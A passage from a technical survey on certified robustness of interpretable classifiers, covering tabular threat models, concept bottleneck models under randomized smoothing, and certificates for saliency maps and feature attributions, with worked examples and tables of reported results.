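Little recent work seems to offer new label certificates for readable trees, rule lists or additive models. The two 2026 papers on neural additive models focus on finding small sufficient sets of features. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) studies the efficiency of robust training and notes that exact verification is generally possible for decision trees but takes a lot of computation. Research also continues on the related problem of verifying an ensemble's sensitivity, such as *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026).

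A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a rule list can have a low error under attack only if its ordinary error is low and one class is much more common than the other. This theorem doesn't certify any particular prediction, but a rule list with threshold tests can be rewritten as a decision tree, so the leaf-box calculation gives the exact radius for each prediction. The tree may need several leaves for a single rule, because an input can fail an earlier rule that has several conditions in more than one way.

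### Threat models for tabular data

Unlike image pixels, the columns of a table usually have different scales. A common solution is to scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1 and apply the same ε to all of them. If incomes range from $0 to $200,000 and ages from 18 to 98, an ε of 0.1 allows changes of up to $20,000 and eight years. Whether those changes are comparable depends on the application. In the experiments by Andriushchenko and Hein, ε ranged from 0.025 on a genetic dataset to 0.3 on breast cancer, so the resulting accuracies are weak evidence of which model would be safer in use.

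For trees, setting a separate limit for each feature adds no difficulty. Chen and colleagues point out that their method works for any box of allowed inputs. A box can fix one feature, let another vary by its measurement error, and allow a third, such as the number of missed payments, only to increase. It can also leave one feature unrestricted and fix all the others, which tests whether that feature alone could change the decision.

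These choices can determine whether a prediction is certified. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score of 1.0, and within the allowed changes income can lower it by 0.3, debt by 0.5 and age by 0.9. Data-entry errors can affect all three inputs, so the score can fall to −0.7. An applicant who adjusts their finances to get a different answer cannot change their age, so the score stays at or above 0.2.

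Costs are harder to include. An applicant might be able to afford to pay off a debt or open a new account, but not both. If each change has a price and the applicant has a fixed total budget, changing one feature leaves less budget for the others, as under ℓ1. For stumps, finding the exact worst case is then the knapsack problem again. Allowing every change that is affordable on its own still gives a sound certificate, but a more conservative one.

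Categories such as occupation have no natural distance between their values. Horváth and colleagues therefore limit how many categorical features can change, and combine this with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit on changes to the numerical ones. Suppose switching occupation can lower the smoothed model's underlying score by at most 0.4, and switching region by at most 0.1. If one switch is allowed, the worst-case drop is 0.4. The certificate subtracts this amount from the scores of all the noisy copies before computing the radius for the numerical features.

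Features can also depend on one another. If a table contains income, debt and the ratio between them, a box that lets each feature change independently includes combinations that no real applicant could have. A certificate over that box still holds for every real combination inside it, but the model may be more robust than the certificate indicates.

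## Concept bottleneck models under randomized smoothing

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, describe images with readable features like those that trees and additive models use. A deep network predicts these features, which are named concepts, and a second stage, often a single linear layer, predicts the label from them.

Certifying the linear layer takes one short calculation. Certifying the first stage is harder because it is an ordinary deep network, with no known limit on how fast the concepts can change as the input changes. Randomized smoothing can certify both stages together without such a limit, but the guarantee then covers a majority vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not the original model.

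### Two ways a bottleneck can fail

Given a photograph of a bird, the first stage might output 112 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each trait, such as "hooked beak". A trait usually counts as present if its value is at least 0.5.

Concepts can flip without changing the predicted label. Suppose "white belly" has a value of 0.52 and a weight of 0.1 in the margin between the two leading species. If the value drops to 0.48, the trait disappears from the explanation, but the margin changes by only 0.004.

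Changes in a few heavily weighted concepts can also flip the label. Suppose the margin is 1 and "hooked beak" has a weight of 5. If the concept's value falls from 0.90 to 0.69, the margin falls by 1.05 and the label changes. The concept still counts as present, so a user who sees only the list of present concepts sees no change.

If the second stage is linear, the formula for linear classifiers gives how far the concepts must move to change the label. Dividing that distance by the first stage's Lipschitz constant gives a radius in image space, as in the composition theorem for prototype classifiers.

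If the second stage receives each concept only as present or absent, the useful quantity is the number of concepts flipped. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and flipping the four relevant concepts would lower it by 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. No single flip can change the label, but flipping the first two concepts lowers the margin by 2.1, which is enough to change it.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* uses the distance formula both to construct attacks and to define a training penalty that rewards larger distances. It reports that, on 15 bird species, the penalty raised the smallest label-changing concept movement from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The second figure can't be a distance between valid concept lists, because the model has 312 concepts with values from 0 to 1, so no two lists are more than √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. If every label change required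 a movement of thousands of units, the second stage would give all valid lists the same label and couldn't distinguish the species.

### Fragile concepts and robust labels

The results of two experimental studies seem to conflict on whether bottlenecks are robust. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* that small image changes easily alter the predicted concepts. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* that models with a bottleneck often still predict the correct label under attacks that fool ordinary networks.

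Sinha and colleagues designed their attacks to change the concepts without changing the label. An erasure attack removes a concept that was present, an introduction attack adds one that was absent, and a confounding attack does both. All three attacks limit how much any pixel can change.

They tested on three datasets. The first was MNIST with 12 added concepts, ten for the digit shown and two for straight and curved lines. The second was CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. The third was a set of knee X-rays with ten medical measurements, such as the size of bone spurs. For each dataset, they drew 500 test images and skipped those with a wrong label or poorly predicted concepts.

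The table shows the percentage of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. For the X-rays, whose concepts are continuous, it shows how often the attack changed a concept's value by more than 2. Joint training fits both stages at once, while sequential training fits the concepts first and then leaves them fixed.

| Model and attack | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, ordinary attack on the label | 4% | 1% | 0% |
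| Joint training, erasure attack | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential training, erasure attack | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Adversarial training on concepts, erasure attack | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that does not target the concepts rarely removes them, so testing only the label would miss this weakness. Each digit has one concept for its identity and one or two for its lines, so removing every line concept but no identity concept would give a success rate below 67%. The digit result is therefore especially odd, because it suggests that in some images the joint model probably kept a label such as "4" while its concepts no longer included "is a 4".

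Sequential training made erasure harder, perhaps because joint training lets the concepts pick up accidental correlations with the label. But sequential training didn't help against the confounding attack on X-rays, where the average concept value moved by 1.06, compared with 0.57 under joint training.

The last row of the table comes from a defence that trains on images altered to produce wrong concepts. It worked well against these attacks but raised the error rate on bird species from 19% with joint training to 28%. The attack sizes are hard to interpret because Sinha and colleagues give limits of 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for X-rays, although their algorithm keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1.

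Rasheed and colleagues instead attacked the predicted label and measured how often it stayed correct. They compared sequential and joint bottlenecks with a conventional network of the same architecture on CUB and on MNIST with concepts. Under projected gradient descent attacks on CUB, the conventional network was more accurate for pixel changes of up to 0.001. At 0.005, just over 1/255, the sequential model was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the conventional one and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint one. On MNIST, the sequential model was 3.7 points more accurate than the conventional network for changes above 0.1.

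Adversarial training removed this advantage, leaving the conventional network about nine points ahead of the bottleneck models on CUB and slightly ahead on MNIST. The conventional network also did better on CUB against two attacks that training hadn't included. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of concepts limits how much a bottleneck model can adapt.

They also argue mathematically that a bottleneck should be more robust, but their conclusion doesn't follow. By the chain rule, the gradient of the label score is the product of the gradients of the two stages, and they reason that this product must be smaller because concepts discard irrelevant detail. However, the first stage can discard detail and still be very steep in the directions that affect the concepts. Their conventional network also has the same layers as the bottleneck models and differs only in training, so the architecture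 alone can't make one gradient smaller than the other.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measure different outputs. Sinha and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the concepts without changing the label. Neither study proves a radius for either output.

### From votes to a radius

The majority vote in randomized smoothing can use any classifier f. For an ℓ2 certificate, each noisy copy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label A, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up B.

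Shifting the input by a vector δ of ℓ2 length r centres the noisy copies on a different point, so A's share of the vote may fall. We know that the copies labelled A have total probability p_A, but not which copies they are. The certificate must therefore cover the worst case, in which the copies labelled A are exactly those that the shift makes least likely.

For Gaussian noise, a copy becomes more likely after the shift the further it lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case, A therefore wins everywhere behind a flat wall perpendicular to δ and loses everywhere beyond it. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. The wall must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the original input to give A the share p_A. The shift brings the centre closer to the wall by r, so A's share is still at least

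Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The label can't change while A's lowest possible share exceeds B's highest, which gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. After a shift of length 0.2, A would still have at least 68% of the vote, but after a shift of length 0.32, A and B could each have 50%.

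*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proved that this bound is tight, unlike earlier guarantees for the same method. This means that no larger radius holds for every classifier with these vote shares, although a particular classifier may be more robust.

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes a simpler version that replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius is the same in the example but smaller when several labels share the remaining votes. If A has 70% and B has 10%, the full formula gives 0.23 and the simpler one gives 0.13.

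More noise doesn't always increase the radius. If σ doubles to 0.5 but the noise changes the shares to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

The proof uses only the classifier's votes, so it covers both stages of a bottleneck at once. It also works for very large models. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits smoothing with the first certificates for classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that other certification methods could not handle.

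### What the vote costs

Programs cannot compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive label A, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A is about 0.87. Using this bound reduces the radius in the example from 0.32 to about 0.28. Sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing too high a bound, in which case the reported radius may be wrong.

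The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same prediction, the lower bound at this confidence is only 0.993, so the radius can't exceed 2.46σ, or 0.62 in the example. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation but raises the limit by only about 55%, to 3.81σ, or 0.95.

Smoothing also makes a concept bottleneck model harder to interpret, because the certified classifier is the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not the bottleneck model itself. Each copy has its own list of concepts, and no single list determines the final label. Averaging the lists doesn't solve this, because the averaged concepts can give a different label from the vote. For example, if a linear second stage gives three copies scores of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, the majority vote is positive, but the averaged concepts give a score of −0.27 and so a negative label.

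A bottleneck also makes it possible to vote separately on whether each concept is present and pass only the winning values to the second stage, which keeps that stage readable. Suppose three concepts win with shares of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60. With σ = 0.25, the simple formula gives them radii of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.06. The whole list is certified to the smallest radius, 0.06. If flipping the third concept can't change the label, the label is certified to 0.32. Each radius would again need a confidence bound, and the allowed chance of error would have to be divided among the concepts. The explanation would consist of the voted concepts, which can differ from those the original model predicts for the clean image.

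### Certifying a number of flipped concepts

Noise can also be added to the concepts. If each concept is either present or absent, the program can flip each one independently with probability ρ and take a vote over the resulting labels. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derived a certificate for this kind of discrete noise. Its radius is the number of concepts that someone can flip without changing the winning label.

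Suppose ρ = 0.2 and label A wins 90% of the votes. If someone flips one concept, only that concept's distribution in the noisy lists changes. Its original value appears in 80% of the lists before the change and 20% afterwards.

In the worst case, A's votes come from all the lists with the original value (80% of the total) and half of the other lists (another 10%). After the change, these groups make up 20% and 40% of all lists, so A still has 60% of the vote. The label is therefore certified against one flip.

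For two flips, 64% of the noisy lists contain both original values, 32% contain one and 4% contain neither. A's votes could come from the whole first group and 26 points of the second. The change swaps the first and last percentages, so A would then have 4% + 26% = 30% of the votes. The same 90% majority therefore can't be certified against two flips, which would require a share of about 96.9%.

This bound is also tight over all classifiers with the same vote shares, but a particular model can be more robust than the bound guarantees. The 2019 paper reports an exhaustive search to check this on an MNIST model and describes its certificate as "reasonably tight" for changes to one pixel.

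A related method, randomized ablation, hides features instead of changing their values. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that it gave the best certificates at the time against changes to a limited number of features. The formulas for randomized ablation don't apply to concept flips, because flipping a concept gives the second stage false information rather than no information.

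A certificate against one flip covers a single concept error, whatever caused it. It covers an image change only if that change can't flip more than one concept. An erasure attack can remove a chosen concept with one small image change, and a confounding attack can alter many concepts at once. On CUB, only about 20% of the concepts that the joint model predicted before or after confounding attacks were predicted both times.

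### A comparison using generated images

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of smoothing to compare bottlenecks with standard classifiers. They argue that earlier studies disagreed because those studies tested different changes and measured different outputs. To control the changes, the researchers used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture. A component added to the generator represents named concepts, which the researchers could flip before the generator produced the image.

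The experiments used two kinds of change. A geometric change moves the latent vector by a limited ℓ2 distance, which alters the picture continuously. A semantic change flips a chosen number of randomly selected concepts in the generator. The classifiers receive only the resulting picture, so a semantic change doesn't directly flip the concepts inside the bottleneck model.

The main comparison was between two classifiers built on the same pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network. One predicted the label directly, and the other used a concept layer added after the network was trained. The datasets were CUB, with 15 generator concepts, and RIVAL-10, with 18 concepts and about 26,000 photographs in ten everyday classes.

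The researchers kept only generated images on which both classifiers agreed, and treated the shared prediction as the correct label. Both classifiers therefore start at 100% accuracy, but this selection excludes images on which the bottleneck had already changed the prediction. Many of those images probably lie near a decision boundary, so both models may look more stable than they would on all images.

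The table shows how often the label changed on CUB, averaged over five random subsets of 200 images. The last column gives p-values after Holm's correction, which accounts for the higher chance of a false positive when researchers make several comparisons.

| Change | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent distance 0.10 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
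| Latent distance 0.30 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent distance 0.50 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Latent distance 0.80 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The bottleneck's label changed more often in all nine comparisons, but only the difference at five flips remains significant at the 0.05 level. Even that difference is less certain than its p-value indicates, because the five subsets could share images. All five were also used to test the same trained classifiers, so the test doesn't measure how much the result would vary with new training runs.

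A changed label may be correct. If the generator changes a bird's wing colour and beak shape, the new picture may show a different species. High flip rates on CUB therefore include both errors and reasonable label changes.

On RIVAL-10, the label rarely changed. Even after ten of the 18 concepts were flipped, it changed in 6.2% of cases for the standard classifier and 6.1% for the bottleneck. When the researchers made the task harder by adding ten classes similar to the original ones, the bottleneck was more stable at a latent distance of 0.30, with the label changing in 6.1% of cases compared with 8.0% for the standard classifier. But when they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the order reversed, with rates of 10.0% for the bottleneck and 6.7% for the standard classifier.

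### Certified radii in latent and concept space

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per image and a 95% confidence level for the certificates. The table gives the CUB results for Gaussian noise on the latent vector. Accuracy is the share of images for which the vote returned the reference label, and the average radius is calculated over only those images.

| σ | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bottleneck | Average radius, standard | Average radius, bottleneck |
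|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.126 | 0.118 |

The bottleneck didn't improve certified robustness on CUB. The standard classifier had a larger average radius at every noise level and higher accuracy at all but the lowest.

The original RIVAL-10 task couldn't distinguish the two models. Both had an average certified radius of about 2.46σ at every noise level, close to the largest radius that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify. The number of samples therefore limited the certified radii, and the models' true radii could be larger and quite different from each other.

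On CUB, the average certified number of concept flips was at most 0.009 for either classifier, so fewer than one in a hundred correct predictions was certified against a single flip. Yet the vote returned the reference label for every image when each concept was flipped with probability 0.05. At this noise level, a certificate against one flip requires a label to receive about 97.4% of the vote, and a label can win comfortably with less.

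On RIVAL-10, the average was exactly 1 flip for both models at ρ = 0.05, which is again the most that can be proved with 1,000 votes. At ρ = 0.20, it was 3.00 for the standard classifier and 3.08 for the bottleneck model. Doubling the number of concepts from 18 to 36 didn't consistently favour either model.

Zhang and colleagues found a different ordering when they attacked the generator and classifier together on CUB with a version of projected gradient descent. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

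| Attack | Size | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck resisted latent attacks better but concept attacks worse. Smoothing raised accuracy under attack in every case, such as from 23.5% to 33.5% for the bottleneck under the larger latent attack. For concept attacks, though, it lowered the bottleneck's accuracy on unaltered images from 100% to 82.5%.

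The latent results are consistent with the certificates, which are lower bounds and covered smoothed classifiers. The attack sizes also seem to be on a different scale from the certified radii. An attack of size 0.01 reduced the smoothed standard classifier's accuracy to 33.5%, although its average certified ℓ2 radius was at least 0.02 at every noise level tested. The attack probably limited the change in each latent coordinate separately, which allows a much larger total ℓ2 change.

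### The prototype test and the limits of the method

On CUB, Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a deep prototype model that bases its predictions on small image parts. They compared it with the standard classifier on 400 generated images on which the two models agreed. PixPNet's label changed more often in all four settings. With latent noise of σ = 0.10, for example, it changed for 44.0% of noisy images, versus 39.2% for the standard classifier.

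PixPNet's certificates were also smaller. At σ = 0.10, its average latent radius was 0.068, compared with 0.103 for the standard classifier and 0.092 for the concept bottleneck. But its vote was slightly more accurate than the standard classifier's, at 82.9% compared with 81.7%. The researchers then flipped the generator's concepts, which now numbered ten. At every noise level, PixPNet and the standard classifier each had a correct prediction certified against one flip for between 1.0% and 1.75% of all images.

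These certificates apply to the generator and the classifier as one system. They cover images that the generator can produce from nearby latent vectors or altered concepts, but a small change to individual pixels may result in an image that it can't produce. The radii therefore can't be converted into pixel radii for real photographs, and they don't show how a bottleneck would perform under the pixel attacks that Sinha, Rasheed and their colleagues used. The tested bottlenecks were also added to frozen networks, so models that learn their concepts from the start may behave differently.

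## Certificates for the explanation

Most certificates so far guarantee a label. An explanation needs its own guarantee, because a limit on how fast a score can change doesn't limit how fast its gradient can change, and many explanations are built from the gradient. Researchers have certified heat maps of influential pixels against small input changes. They have also certified sets of selected features, but those certificates guarantee that the label stays the same when the model sees more of the input.

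### Stable scores with unstable gradients

The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Suppose a classifier has the score |x| + 1 and gives the gradient as its explanation. At x = 0.01 the score is 1.01, so the label is certified for all changes shorter than 1.01. The explanation reverses if x falls by more than 0.01.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 keeps the gradient's length at or below 1, but the gradient can still point in a completely different direction at a nearby input. One way to rule this out is to stay inside a single linear region of a ReLU network, where the gradient is constant. Lee and colleagues certify the distance over which this holds, but that distance is very short in practice.

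The other way is to limit how fast the gradient changes. If an input change of length r can move the gradient by at most Kr, a gradient entry of 0.6 keeps its sign for all changes shorter than 0.6/K. If the second-largest entry is 0.3, the first stays larger for all changes shorter than (0.6 − 0.3)/(√2·K), which is about 0.21 when K = 1. The √2 appears for the same reason as in the margin formula.

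ReLU networks have no finite K in general, because their gradients jump between linear regions. Averaging the score over Gaussian noise gives a finite K. If a score is 1-Lipschitz and the noise has standard deviation σ, the gradient of the averaged score satisfies the condition with K = √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. No smaller constant works for every 1-Lipschitz score, because the gradient of the averaged |x| changes at exactly this rate at zero. With σ = 0.25, K is about 3.2 and the radius in the example falls to 0.066. The averaged score is still 1-Lipschitz, so the same model can have a certificate for its label and another for its gradient. Deep networks require estimating the average by sampling, so both certificates would need a correction for sampling error.

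### Gradients trained with an optimal-transport loss

*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) uses a training loss that determines the gradient's direction. For two classes, the loss rewards a large difference between the classes' average scores. It also penalizes every example whose score is on the wrong side of zero, or on the correct side by less than a margin m.

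Without that penalty, the largest difference that a 1-Lipschitz score can achieve equals the smallest average distance over all matchings of one class's examples to the other's. The matching with the smallest average distance is called the optimal transport plan. The penalty changes the matching problem but keeps its general form.

Serrurier and colleagues prove that if a score f minimises the loss exactly, the line along the gradient at almost every example x leads to x's partner in the other class. If the two classes are also at least ε apart and m is less than 2ε, the point x − f(x)∇f(x) lies on the decision boundary. No closer point has a different label, so |f(x)| is the exact robust radius and the gradient gives the direction of the shortest change that alters the label. They interpret the changed input as a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to differ for the model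 to give the other label.

The proofs apply to an exact minimiser and to examples from the two classes, but a trained network only approximates the minimiser. The proofs also don't limit how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the negative examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), in equal numbers, and the positive examples form a small symmetric cluster around the origin. For a suitable m, one exact minimiser is the distance to the nearest negative example minus 0.5. Its gradient is (−1, 0) at (0.01, 0) and (0, −1) at (0, 0.01), so an explanation based on the gradient highlights only the first feature at one input and only the second at the other. The inputs are only 0.014 apart, and each has a score and a robust radius of 0.49. Both gradients are correct, since each lies along the shortest line to the boundary.

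In experiments, these networks nevertheless produced better maps than ordinary networks with similar architectures. The table gives results for saliency maps, which show the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Stability is the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images, converted from the reported distances. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance of a set of pixels and the fall in the score when noise replaces them. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and its results are for the label "mustache".

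| Dataset | Stability, 1-Lipschitz | Stability, ordinary | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.156 | −0.001 |
| CelebA | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.244 | 0.052 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.240 | 0.004 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks do better in every row, but a correlation of 0.4 still means the order of the pixels changes a lot between nearby images. The constraint also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the 1-Lipschitz network reached 67% and the ordinary one 75%.

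The researchers also compared the maps with ClickMe, a dataset of the parts of ImageNet photographs that people consider important. They measured agreement by rank correlation, scaled by how well people agree with one another. The maps from the 1-Lipschitz networks matched the human data more closely than those from over 100 other networks did, including one trained to match human maps.

This is evidence of a clearer map but not a certificate, because agreement on unaltered photographs doesn't show how much a photograph can change before its map changes.

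### Certifying which pixels rank highest

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) certify how many of the most important pixels remain important after a small change to the input. Earlier attacks had distorted saliency maps without changing the label, and researchers measured the damage by the top-K overlap, the number of pixels that rank among the K most important both before and after the attack.

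The certificate applies randomized smoothing to the map instead of the label. A program computes a saliency map for each noisy copy of the image, scales its values to between 0 and 1, and averages the maps. If one pixel has an average of a and another has a lower average of b, their order can't reverse under any ℓ2 change shorter than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

This is the formula for label votes, with average importance in place of vote shares. For σ = 0.25, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the radius is 0.16.

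A counting argument turns these comparisons into a guarantee about the overlap. Suppose K = 10 and the pixel ranked 6th is certain to stay ahead of the pixel ranked 14th. The top six pixels then all stay ahead of every pixel ranked 14th or lower. If the top six all remain in the top ten, the overlap is at least 6. If one of them drops out, every pixel in the new top ten must rank above it, so only the three pixels originally ranked 11th to 13th can enter, and the overlap is at least 7. In either case, at least six of the original ten remain.

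This certificate takes a lot of computation for large images, because the sampling error bound must hold for every entry of the map at once. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. With 50 noisy copies and 95% confidence, each average could be off by 0.395, so the program could certify the order of two entries only if their averages differed by at least 0.79, even for a tiny input change. With 8,192 copies, the possible error falls to 0.031.

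Even then, the certificates for the averaged maps were practically useless. Levine and colleagues therefore set the largest values in each noisy map, such as the top 10%, to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top, and the certificates become useful on ImageNet.

This version also gives a simple guarantee for individual pixels. If each copy marks its top 10% of pixels, the averages of all pixels add up to 10% of the number of pixels, so at most 20% of pixels can have an average of one half or more. With enough samples, a pixel marked in at least half of the copies is therefore certain to stay in roughly the top 20% when the input change is much smaller than the noise.

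The method works with any classifier and can certify much larger images than the linear-region calculation, but the certified changes are very small. The ImageNet certificates covered ℓ2 changes of length 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If all the colour values change equally, each can move by about one-fiftieth of one step on the 255-step scale from black to white.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether training for robust labels would protect the saliency map. They attacked the maps of two MNIST networks and measured the overlap among the top quarter of pixels. The overlap was 58.5% for an adversarially trained network and 57.3% for an ordinary one. Adversarial training that targeted the map itself raised the overlap above 80%, but without a certificate.

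### A verdict for each pixel

An overlap of 80% doesn't show which pixels could drop out. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the map as a segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. In each noisy copy, a pixel is classed as important if it ranks in the top K%, and as unimportant otherwise. The method certifies a pixel's class if the pixel has that class in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise it abstains.

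For σ = 0.15, the 75% threshold gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.10. The program estimates the shares from 100 copies, and the verdicts hold with 99.9% confidence. They appear as marks on the original image, so a user can see which parts of the explanation are certified to survive a small change.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the best balance across their tests. RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Plain gradients and several related methods had almost no certified pixels when applied at the input layer.

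At the network's last spatial layer, however, plain gradients were among the most robust methods on a ResNet-18, because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To check whether the certified pixels were informative, the researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a square, asked for an explanation of one class, and measured how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the photograph of that class. The last-layer gradient maps did no better than chance.

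A certified explanation can therefore be useless, just as a constant classifier can be useless despite an infinite robust radius. A second test removed the pixels certified as important and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. Confidence fell steeply for the grid patterns too, so this test alone would have made those maps look faithful. The drop probably occurred because deleting pixels in a grid damages the image wherever the object is.

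### Revealing more of the input

A different kind of guarantee starts from an explanation that selects part of the input. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier recognises a goldfish from a selected quarter of a photograph, but changes its answer to "axolotl" when one more patch is revealed. The selected pixels then don't explain the prediction well, since it depends on the rest of the image staying hidden.

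An explanation is stable if revealing any further features leaves the label unchanged. If the image has 64 patches and the explanation selects 16, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) ways to reveal the other 48, too many to test. The certificate instead guarantees that the label stays the same when any r or fewer additional patches are revealed. A second version starts from the full image and guarantees the same when any r or fewer unselected patches are hidden.

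The method, multiplicative smoothing, randomly hides features so that each remains visible with probability λ, and averages the classifier's class probabilities. Revealing one more feature makes a difference only in the share λ of copies that keep it. In those copies, a probability can change by at most 1, so its average changes by at most λ. If the gap between the two highest averages is G, the label can't change until the number of revealed features reaches

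r = G / (2λ)

With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, r = 2.4, so revealing any two features is safe. Gaussian noise on the mask wouldn't work as well, because it would make a hidden feature's multiplier nonzero and let information about the feature through.

The average can be computed without random sampling. For λ = 1/4, the program can divide the features into four groups and evaluate the model on one group at a time. Each feature is then visible in exactly one of the four copies, so revealing it can change the average by at most 1/4. The proof depends only on the fraction of copies in which each feature is visible, so the features don't have to be hidden independently. Xue and colleagues used a finer version with 64 masks, which gives exact averages and a certificate without a confidence level.

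Larger radii require hiding more of the image. Since G can't exceed 1, r is at most 1/(2λ). The table shows this limit and how many of the 64 patches the classifier receives on average.

| λ | Largest possible r | Patches visible, full image | Patches visible, selected quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

At λ = 1/8, a certificate for revealing patches depends on how confident the classifier is when given only two patches on average, so on 2,000 ImageNet images, certificates that started from the full image were larger than those that started from the selected part. Stronger smoothing also lowered accuracy, especially for a ResNet-50 and less for two transformers, one for images and one for text. The certificates seem conservative, since attacks on 250 images often had to alter up to half of the patches to change the label.

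These guarantees cover revealing more features, not small-norm changes. Revealing a patch can change hundreds of pixel values by large amounts, but only to their values in the original image. The guarantees don't cover a slight change to a patch that is already visible. They also assume a fixed selection, so they don't show whether the explanation method would select the same patches for a slightly different image.

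### Most additions instead of all additions

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures how many additions of features to an explanation preserve the label, rather than requiring that all of them do. The stability rate at r is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the label unchanged. The method estimates this rate by running the original classifier on randomly chosen additions, so the model doesn't have to be smoothed.

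To estimate the rate within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the program needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, regardless of image size. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough.

Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, meaning that no addition changes the label. If 459 random additions all preserve the label, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of additions change it. This is much weaker than a proof for all additions. In their experiments, images had 196 patches and explanations selected 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more. Up to about 5,300 of these could still change the label. Multiplicative smoothing could prove that none of them do, but only for the smoothed classifier and only if the gap is large enough.

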